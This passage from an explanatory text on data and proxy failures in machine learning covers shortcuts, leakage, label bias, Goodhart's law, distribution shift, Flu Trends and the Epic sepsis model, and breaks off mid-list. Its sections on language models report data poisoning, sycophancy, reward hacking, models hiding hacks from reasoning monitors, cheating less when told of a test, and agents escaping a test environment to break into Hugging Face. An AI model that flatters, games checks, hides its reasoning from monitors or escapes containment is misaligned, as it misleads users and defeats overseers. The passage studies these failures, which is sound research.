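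Researchers started with about 40 million captioned web images whose files still listed the camera settings, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. From these they drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each, in which the link between topic and camera settings was weakened, left at its natural level or strengthened. They then used each trained encoder to search for a picture with the same content as a given picture but taken with a different type of camera. The stronger the link had been in training, the more the camera type interfered with the search.

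In another experiment, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet photographs with JPEG settings that depended on each photograph's category, and varied the strength of that dependence. When it was strong, networks became worse at recognising ordinary images and more sensitive to traces of other processing, such as resizing, but a weak dependence had no noticeable effect on recognition. The link between JPEG settings and category in the original ImageNet is very weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these traces probably do little harm on familiar photographs, though they matter more when cameras and file formats change.

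Replacing photographs with AI-generated images did not remove the traces. Networks trained on generated images, all saved with the same JPEG settings, were about as sensitive as networks trained on ImageNet. The image generator had learned from web photographs and apparently reproduced their traces.

### The habits of people who label

A label is usually somebody's judgement, and people differ in how readily they make it. In the pneumonia study, Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other hospitals used. Zech and colleagues attribute Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate partly to this and partly to sicker patients.

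Differences in labelling between hospitals can create a cue even when their patients are alike. Suppose two hospitals each have 100 X-rays, of which 10 show clear pneumonia and 10 are doubtful. Hospital A labels the doubtful ones positive and hospital B labels them negative. If the doubtful images look alike apart from traces of the hospital, a network that does not use those traces will get 10 of the 200 labels wrong whichever way it classifies the doubtful images. A network that uses the traces to identify the hospital can get all 200 right. The second network would also score higher on a test set labelled in the same way, although it is no better at finding pneumonia.

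Consistent habits are a greater risk here than scattered mistakes. In one public collection, Pedersen and colleagues found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases. Such errors make training data less accurate, but they become a cue only if they follow a pattern the model can detect.

Written records also reflect the habits of the people who write them. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration examined a set of health records used to study stigmatising language by doctors. The Jerusalem Post reports that the doctor's specialty carried the highest risk of bias, exceeding that of the patient's sex or race for several tasks. This may be because each specialty has its own vocabulary, which would let a model identify the specialty and base its predictions on it.

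### Overlap between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information from the test examples gets into training, for instance because the same patient appears in both sets. The model can then score well by recognising the patient.

Pritha and colleagues used 25,853 small images cut from microscope slides of 51 patients' lymph nodes to train and test a tumour detector. The detector was a simple classifier trained on the output of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision encoder. When they divided the images at random, so that tissue from the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets, the AUC was 0.998. When they kept each patient's images together, it was 0.849.

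The size of the effect depended on the encoder. The score for Phikon, which had been trained on microscope slides, dropped only from 1.000 to 0.990. Phikon also recognised individual slides very well, but what it had learned about tumours carried over from one patient to another. Leakage therefore doesn't always inflate a score by much, but nobody can tell by how much without repeating the test on a clean split.

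In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage that affected nearly 300 papers in 17 fields. Second-hand data make such mistakes easier because the information needed to prevent them may be missing. The Indiana X-rays, for example, came without patient identifiers, so Zech and colleagues could not have reliably split the data by patient. They avoided the problem in their pneumonia experiments by using the Indiana data only for testing.

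People repost the same photographs online in different sizes, and they discuss exam questions and published test sets, sometimes with the answers. A developer who trains a system on data scraped from a large part of the web may therefore have trained it on the test without knowing it. Removing exact copies helps, but it won't catch a translated or reworded question.

### Data planted on purpose

The traces described so far are accidental. Scraping also lets strangers contribute to a model's training on purpose, because anyone can publish a page that a developer may later collect. Researchers call this data poisoning.

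A few bad pages can affect a language model even when they are a tiny fraction of its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models a hidden unwanted behaviour. The number stayed roughly the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

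So developers cannot rely on a large volume of good data for protection, and they learn little about this risk from knowing that 99.99 percent of a training set is clean. The experiment was limited to a simple, fairly harmless behaviour and to models that are small by current standards, and a real attacker would also have to get the pages past a developer's filters. But one person could easily produce 250 documents. A developer who commissions data can at least know who supplied them.

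### The case for breadth

Despite these problems, scraped data can make a model more robust than a smaller, carefully chosen collection. The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) compared CLIP with a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both scored 76.2 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but on sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2 percent and the standard network 25.2 percent.

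CLIP differed from the standard network in several ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that the breadth of its training data was the reason. Fang and colleagues (2022) varied the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They concluded that the diversity of the training images explained most of the gain and that learning from captions explained little. The web is full of sketches, so sketches are less new to CLIP. That is a fair objection to the test, but it is also an advantage of broad data for users, since less of what they show the model will be new to it.

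There is similar evidence for text. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks and colleagues found that language models first trained on large, general collections of text lost less accuracy on text from unfamiliar sources than earlier kinds of model did. More varied training text also appeared to help.

Even the pneumonia study offers some support for pooling. In Indiana, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815, while those trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored 0.725 and 0.756. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance. But it is quite possible that pooling both improved the network and inflated its score on familiar data.

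Collecting data from many sources helps by weakening the link between the traces a source leaves and the answer. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a paper on scanners that use light and sound, makes this argument for medical devices. Data from many devices make any one device's fingerprint less predictive, but only if diagnoses are balanced across devices. If each new clinic contributes data only from its sickest patients, adding clinics won't help.

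Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, found an example in detectors of fake speech. In a standard training collection, real and fake recordings differed in their stretches of silence. Adding a newer collection strengthened this cue, because its training recordings had the same bias.

The camera experiment separates variety from volume more directly, because its three training sets were the same size. Encoders were best at recognising what the images showed when trained on the set with the weakest link between topic and camera settings, and worst when trained on the set with the strongest link. Stojnić and colleagues could find enough pictures of each topic taken with unusual settings to build the weak-link set because they had 40 million scraped images to choose from.

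## What goes wrong when a proxy stands in for the goal

A training set can represent every hospital and scanner type evenly and still record the wrong quantity. Builders often use a proxy because the goal is hard to record. Nobody can directly observe a patient's need for care, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Medical bills and early missed payments are easier to record or arrive sooner, so builders train models to predict those instead, just as search companies count clicks.

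A proxy can mislead even when a model predicts it perfectly. It may be lower for one group than for another with the same need. It may also contain errors that have little effect on average but a large one among the highest scores.

### A proxy that is lower for one group

Suppose a health system offers extra nursing support to its sickest patients and selects them by expected cost. Patients in group A cost 1,000 dollars a year per point of need. Equally ill patients in group B cost 700 dollars per point, perhaps because they live further from a clinic and go less often. If the system admits anyone whose expected cost is at least 8,000 dollars, group A patients qualify at a need of 8, but group B patients don't qualify until their need reaches about 11.4 (8,000 / 700). The system therefore turns away a group B patient with a need of 11 while admitting a less sick group A patient with a need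 of 8.

More data would not help, because a model that predicted cost exactly would still produce these thresholds. Testing the model's accuracy would reveal no problem in either group, because the test would compare predicted costs with actual costs.

Extra information can even make the selection worse. A model given only each patient's need must predict the same cost per point of need for everyone, so it ranks patients correctly by need. If its builders add a postcode that reveals the patient's group, its cost predictions improve but its ranking gets worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* analyses this effect and gives the rule that builders should leave out a feature if, after accounting for the other features, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the goal in the other.

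Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a bias of this kind in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. For 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital, they compared the algorithm's risk scores with the patients' later health. The hospital automatically considered patients for the care program if their scores were in the top 3 percent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

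The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because they had less access to care. To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the threshold were equally sick in both groups. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

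The researchers also trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label:

| What the model predicts | Black share of the highest-risk patients |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

Changing the label therefore nearly doubled the Black share without any new information about the patients. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so poor access to care can lower this number too.

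*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The exact figures are therefore limited evidence about other hospitals. However, the program's developer found the same bias in its own national data on 3.7 million patients, and a label that combined cost with health reduced that bias by 84 percent.

### Selecting on a noisy score

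A proxy without any group bias can still mislead when someone uses it to pick the best cases. Suppose the goal value G follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. The proxy score P is G plus random noise, which is independent of G and follows a bell curve with the same spread and a mean of zero. The expected goal value of a case with score p is then:

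$$E[G \mid P=p] - 50 = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_N^2}\,(p-50) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-50)$$

Here σ² is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, of the goal (G) or the noise (N). Because the two variances are equal, on average half of a case's lead over the mean comes from the goal and half from noise. A case that scores 60 has an expected goal value of 55, which is 5 points below its score. A case that scores 90 has an expected goal value of 70, which is 20 points below its score.

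The error therefore grows as the selection gets stricter. The table shows the results of picking the highest-scoring of several candidates. In the last column, one candidate in 1,000 exploits a scoring flaw that adds 100 points to its score and nothing to its goal value.

| Number of candidates | Winner's expected score, noise only | Winner's expected goal value, noise only | Winner's expected goal value, with rare exploits |
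|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 61 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 60 |

If the score is only noisy, a wider search still finds better candidates, though the score exaggerates the improvement. Rare exploits can make a wider search give worse results. A group of 10 candidates has a 1 percent chance of including an exploit, but a group of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance, and an exploit is almost always selected when present. Searching through 1,000 candidates then gives a worse result than searching through 100.

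This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The noise example is a mild form, since the measure becomes less informative but still tends to rise with progress toward the goal. Exploits are more serious because they raise the score without advancing the goal. People can also change their behaviour in response to a score, which alters the correlation.

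### From clicks to watch time

Clicks are implicit feedback, which builders collect by recording what people do rather than asking them questions. In *A Machine Learning Architecture for Optimizing Web Search Engines*, Boyan, Freitag and Joachims (1996) tested whether such feedback could measure the quality of a search engine. Their engine covered about 30,000 pages at Carnegie Mellon University. For each query, it chose at random between a ranking that counted the query's words, a standard ranking that gave rare words more weight, and a ranking with hand-tuned settings. The researchers calculated the average position of the clicked pages in each of the three rankings. A low number meant that people had chosen pages near the top.

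Users mostly clicked on results near the top, however good the ranking was. When they saw the word-count ranking, the pages they clicked had an average position of 6.3 in that ranking and 28.9 in the hand-tuned one. When they saw the hand-tuned ranking, the pages they clicked had an average position of 6.0 in that ranking and 48.5 in the word-count one. Each ranking looked better when judged by the clicks it had produced, so a company that tested a new ranking only on clicks from its old one would tend to keep the old one.

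A relevant page far down the list gets fewer clicks than an equally relevant page at the top, just as a patient with poor access to care produces lower hospital bills. Boyan and colleagues knew where this bias came from, so they could correct for it by giving equal weight to the clicks from each ranking. The average positions were then 36.3 for word counting, 25.9 for the standard ranking and 16.2 for the hand-tuned one, which was the order they expected. They also had a program adjust the settings to improve this measure. The resulting ranking scored 13.7, against 14.1 for the hand-tuned one over the same longer period, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

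*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) reports that ranking by click rate often promoted deceptive videos that people did not finish, so YouTube ranked videos by expected watch time instead. Ranking by watch time makes misleading titles less effective, but it still counts an hour that the viewer regrets as a success.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured the difference between users' behaviour and their satisfaction on Twitter. They asked users about posts chosen by the site's engagement-based algorithm and posts from a feed that showed the newest first. The algorithm amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose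 for them.

### Human ratings of language models

Chatbots run on language models, which first learn to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Predicting the next word is a poor proxy for being useful, because much of that writing is wrong or unhelpful. Developers therefore add a stage in which people compare or rate answers. They usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The reward model is a proxy for the raters' opinions, which are in turn a proxy for what is good for the user.

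Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested how far developers can optimise answers against a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers against a small model, the scores it gave kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. Human ratings can also mislead, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023).

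OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT in April 2025. On April 24 and 25, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had kept the flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

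Before the release, OpenAI tested the new model with a small group of users. Their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured flattery, and the company released the model because users had responded well. The trial relied on users' approval, as the new reward did, so it was badly suited to detecting answers that people liked too much.

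OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can rate an answer within seconds but may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

### Automatic tests

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can mark. The program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run the model's code against a set of tests. Flattery doesn't affect these checks, but they cover only what their designers thought to include. A model is said to be reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the marking instead of doing the task properly.

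*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such tests can overstate the quality of code. The researchers gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small tool for reading data files to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and repeatedly run tests that checked each feature separately. A second, hidden set of tests combined the same features, as a real user would. In a database task, for example, the visible tests joined and grouped tables separately, while the hidden tests required both in one query. The specification covered everything in the hidden tests, so a program that met it would pass both sets.

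Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests. On tasks whose reference solution was under 10,000 lines, the worst gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points. On those over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that compiled nothing and looked up the answers to the tests instead. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings the worst cases got worse, as they did with the wide search for high scores in the table.

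The researchers treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. A large program can also fail because its author made an honest mistake in fitting the parts together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that some of the failures were due to limited skill. Either way, the visible score is misleading for the person who will use the program.

Developers can look for deliberate exploits by reading a model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. This text sometimes includes a plan to fake a result. Such statements are useful for monitoring, but if training punishes them, their absence becomes a proxy for good behaviour.

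*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not produce a released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent at the end.

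If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking in the solutions, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the model was hacking more. In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less, though it does not show that the penalty caused the extra hacking. Google cites this result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

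The most serious known case of reward hacking happened outside training. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Some newer models rarely cheat in tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. It gives rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA reports a rate of 4.1 percent on the same benchmark for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

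These rates are proxies too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports cheating rates of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on a different benchmark. In one scenario, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions stated that the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. This comparison is tentative because it covers a single scenario and the experiment took only a couple of days, but it raises the possibility that a low rate partly reflects a model's ability to recognise a test.

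### The case for using proxies

How much harm a proxy does depends on how closely it follows the goal. If the noise in the earlier example had only a ninth of the goal's variance, a selected case would keep 90 percent of its apparent lead over the mean. Averaging nine readings of the noisier proxy would give the same improvement if their errors were independent. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the readings share, so nine years of medical bills would still understate a group B patient's need by 30 percent.

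Careful interpretation can also make a crude proxy more useful. A click on the third search result shows little by itself, but if the user skipped the second result to get there, they probably preferred the third. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Query Chains*, inferred such preferences from clicks and from how people reworded failed searches. They checked these preferences against people's explicit judgments in a controlled study. A search engine trained on them produced better rankings than one with fixed settings.

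Asking people what they want is not always more accurate than observing what they do. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button asked users for their opinion, yet it helped produce a flattering chatbot. OpenAI also notes that no single default personality could suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. When Milli and colleagues ranked Twitter posts by users' stated preferences, the feed contained less anger and hostility but possibly more posts that supported the users' existing views. Someone who asks for serious news and then watches football may be describing an aspiration or giving in to a habit, and neither the request nor the viewing history is enough to decide which one a recommender should serve.

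The hospital's goal is easier to agree on, because the extra care is meant for the sickest patients. Checking a proxy against that goal can take little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* applied a method called AEquity to the health-cost case, comparing total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible labels. AEquity needed only 1,024 patients' records, 3 percent of those available, to identify the least biased label.

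## What happens when the world changes around a model

Even a model trained on balanced data with a valid label reflects only the conditions those data came from. Its weights usually stay fixed after training, but diseases spread, hospitals replace their equipment and people change how they search the web. Whether the model keeps working depends on which part of the relationship between inputs and answers has changed.

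### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as a patient's test results, and y the answer, such as whether the patient has a disease. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines the main kinds of shift by splitting this distribution in two equivalent ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

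P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) describes how likely each answer is for a given input. P(y) describes how common each answer is, and P(x|y) describes what cases with a given answer look like. The medical examples in the table come from *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026).

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
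|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | A model trained on younger patients meets older ones |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | A disease is rarer at the new hospital but has the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | $P(x)$, in the pure case | A new treatment protocol changes what happens to similar patients |

A model can still work well under covariate shift if it has learned the right answers for the inputs that become more common, but its average accuracy may change. Suppose a model is right for 95 percent of patients under 65 and 75 percent of older patients. If 10 percent of patients are older, its overall accuracy is 93 percent. If half are older, it is 85 percent, even though its accuracy within each age group is the same.

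The developers could have predicted the 85 percent from their old test results by giving each older patient 5 times the original weight and each younger patient 0.56 times the original weight. They can reweight the training examples in the same way. But if the old data contained no patients over 65, no reweighting would show how well the model performs on them.

Concept shift is harder to handle because the correct answers have changed for some inputs. Doctors caused such a shift when they redefined sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The newer definition, Sepsis-3, relies on signs of organ failure instead of inflammation, so the same patient can have sepsis under one definition and not the other. To adapt a model, developers need new labels or at least explicit knowledge of the new rule.

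A learned shortcut can also turn a harmless change into a harmful one. The classifier in the earlier example relied on a marker printed on hospital scans. For patients with the real sign but no marker, the chance of disease was 23 percent at the first hospital and 85 percent at the second, which printed its markers at random. P(y|x) therefore changed for a model that used both features, but not for one that used only the sign.

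### When a disease becomes rarer

Label shift can make a model's alarms much less useful even if its accuracy on sick patients and on healthy patients stays the same. Suppose the model raises an alarm for 90 percent of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of healthy ones (its specificity). The table shows the results for 10,000 patients before and after the disease becomes rarer.

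| | 20% of patients are sick | 2% of patients are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 2,000 | 200 |
| True alarms | 1,800 | 180 |
| False alarms | 800 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The problem doesn't show up in accuracy or AUC. AUC compares a random sick patient with a random healthy one, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. But for staff, the share of alarms that turn out to be true has fallen from two in three to fewer than one in six.

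A hospital can easily correct for a change in the disease rate if it knows the new rate. An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by nine, because a sick patient is nine times as likely as a healthy one to trigger it. If the rate is 20 percent, an alarm raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4. If it is 2 percent, the odds rise from 1:49 to 9:49.

The hospital may even be able to estimate the new rate without diagnosing anyone, by a method from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. If π is the share of patients who are sick, the model raises alarms for a share r of all patients:

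$$r = 0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{r-0.1}{0.8}$$

In the second column, r is 11.6 percent, which gives the correct rate of 2 percent. The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. With two categories, it only has to raise alarms at different rates for sick and healthy patients.

The method depends on P(x|y) staying the same. Suppose the hospital also buys a scanner that raises the false alarm rate among healthy patients from 10 to 15 percent. The model now flags 16.5 percent of patients, and the formula estimates that 8 percent are sick, four times the true figure.

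Mistaking one kind of shift for another has a similar effect. Suppose the hospital knows only whether the alarm went off for each patient, and the alarm rate falls from 26 to 11.6 percent. Under label shift, 2 percent of patients are now sick and 16 percent of alarms are true. Under covariate shift, patients with the same alarm result are as likely to be sick as before, so 69 percent of alarms are still true and about 10 percent of patients are sick. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish these two shifts. The hospital would need some confirmed diagnoses or outside knowledge of what had changed.

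Knowing what causes what can help with this choice. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) argues that we should expect P(y|x) to stay stable only when a model predicts effects from causes. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) points out that many classifiers instead predict causes from effects. A diagnostic model, for example, infers a disease from its symptoms. Label shift is then often the more natural assumption, since a disease can become rarer without its symptoms changing.

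Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift, and Butler and colleagues consider this the usual case in healthcare. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (2026) studies one such combination, in which label shift and covariate shift occur one after the other. When shifts are combined, a correction designed for one kind can fail. In a hypothetical example from Butler and colleagues, two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings at each. Reweighting the data does not correct this difference, and the solution is to calibrate the equipment.

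### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu activity from web searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but Google's estimates were available one to two weeks sooner.

*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google built the model. Google counted how often people in each state made each of 50 million common searches every week. A program selected the searches that had best followed the CDC's figures, and a simple formula converted their share of all searches into an estimate of doctor visits. The developers did not need a theory of why people made these searches.

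*Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* describes a flu model fitted to data from 2003 to 2007 and tested on the 2007–08 flu season. Across nine regions, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, where 1 would mean that the two moved exactly in step. The test data were new, but they came from another ordinary winter.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) points out that Google Flu Trends chose its searches from 50 million candidates by matching them to only 1,152 data points. If an unrelated search had a one-in-a-million chance of matching closely enough, about 50 would have matched by luck, which is more than the 45 searches the model used. The paper calls the model "part flu detector, part winter detector", even after Google's engineers had removed some misleading searches by hand, such as those about high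 school basketball, whose season overlaps with that of flu.

In spring 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1, reached the United States outside the usual season. From late March to early August, the model's correlation with the CDC's figures was 0.29, down from 0.91 in earlier years. The correlation recovered to 0.92 in the second wave, but the model still underestimated how much flu there was.

Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up nearly half of the search volume that the model counted. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than expected from past flu seasons. This was concept shift, because the same number of searches now corresponded to more flu. Searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the CDC's figures closely.

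Google released a new version in September 2009. It used about 160 searches, and those about flu symptoms made up 69 percent of the total search volume. Its correlation with the first wave was 0.95, but this is weak evidence because the developers had trained it on that wave. Its correlation of 0.99 with the second wave is more convincing because most of that wave came after the training data ended.

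The new version later erred in the other direction. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point in the 2012–13 season they were more than double the CDC's. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that it also put that season's peak three weeks late. Lazer and colleagues found that a projection from three-week-old CDC figures was more accurate. Combining such projections with Google's estimates cut Google's average error by about half, so the searches did contain useful information.

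Lazer and colleagues doubt that the main cause of the overestimates was news coverage leading healthy people to search for flu, which was a common explanation. The overestimates lasted for more than two years, and Flu Trends had coped with earlier media panics. They suspect changes to Google's search engine instead. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both features could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu.

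Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold also rose and fell with the model's errors, which supports the explanation but does not prove it. Google never published the model's full list of searches, and outsiders could not rerun the model with the old search engine. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on tools for tracking outbreaks.

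### The Epic Sepsis Model

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic records software many American hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis during 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18 percent) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67 percent). About 12 percent of the stays it flagged involved sepsis, compared with 7 percent of all stays.

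Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model to the hospital. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more than 67 percent of cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Identifying the 183 patients is a real benefit, but staff would have faced about 38 alerts for each one. The objection about local tuning is stronger, because the test did not measure how well a tuned model would have done.

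The two results differed not only because the hospital changed but also because the two analyses defined sepsis differently and counted different scores. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh says Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a less useful question.

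The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) reports that the model could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones before treatment.

A 2023 study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals provides stronger evidence that the Epic sepsis model's performance depends on the hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A pure label shift would have left the AUC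 unchanged, so the patients themselves, or the way hospitals recorded them, must have differed too. Patients with several illnesses may have abnormal readings even without sepsis, which would make them harder to distinguish from patients who have it.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in each hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35 percent, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent, so the share of patients with an alert went from 9 to 21 percent. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained.

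These figures show that the model's inputs shifted, but the researchers did not measure whether it became less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It had started work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan validation appeared, and it adopted the Sepsis-3 definition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals can also retrain this version on their own records. Three groups published tests of it in 2026:

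- Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested locally tuned versions at four health systems.
- Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to staff.
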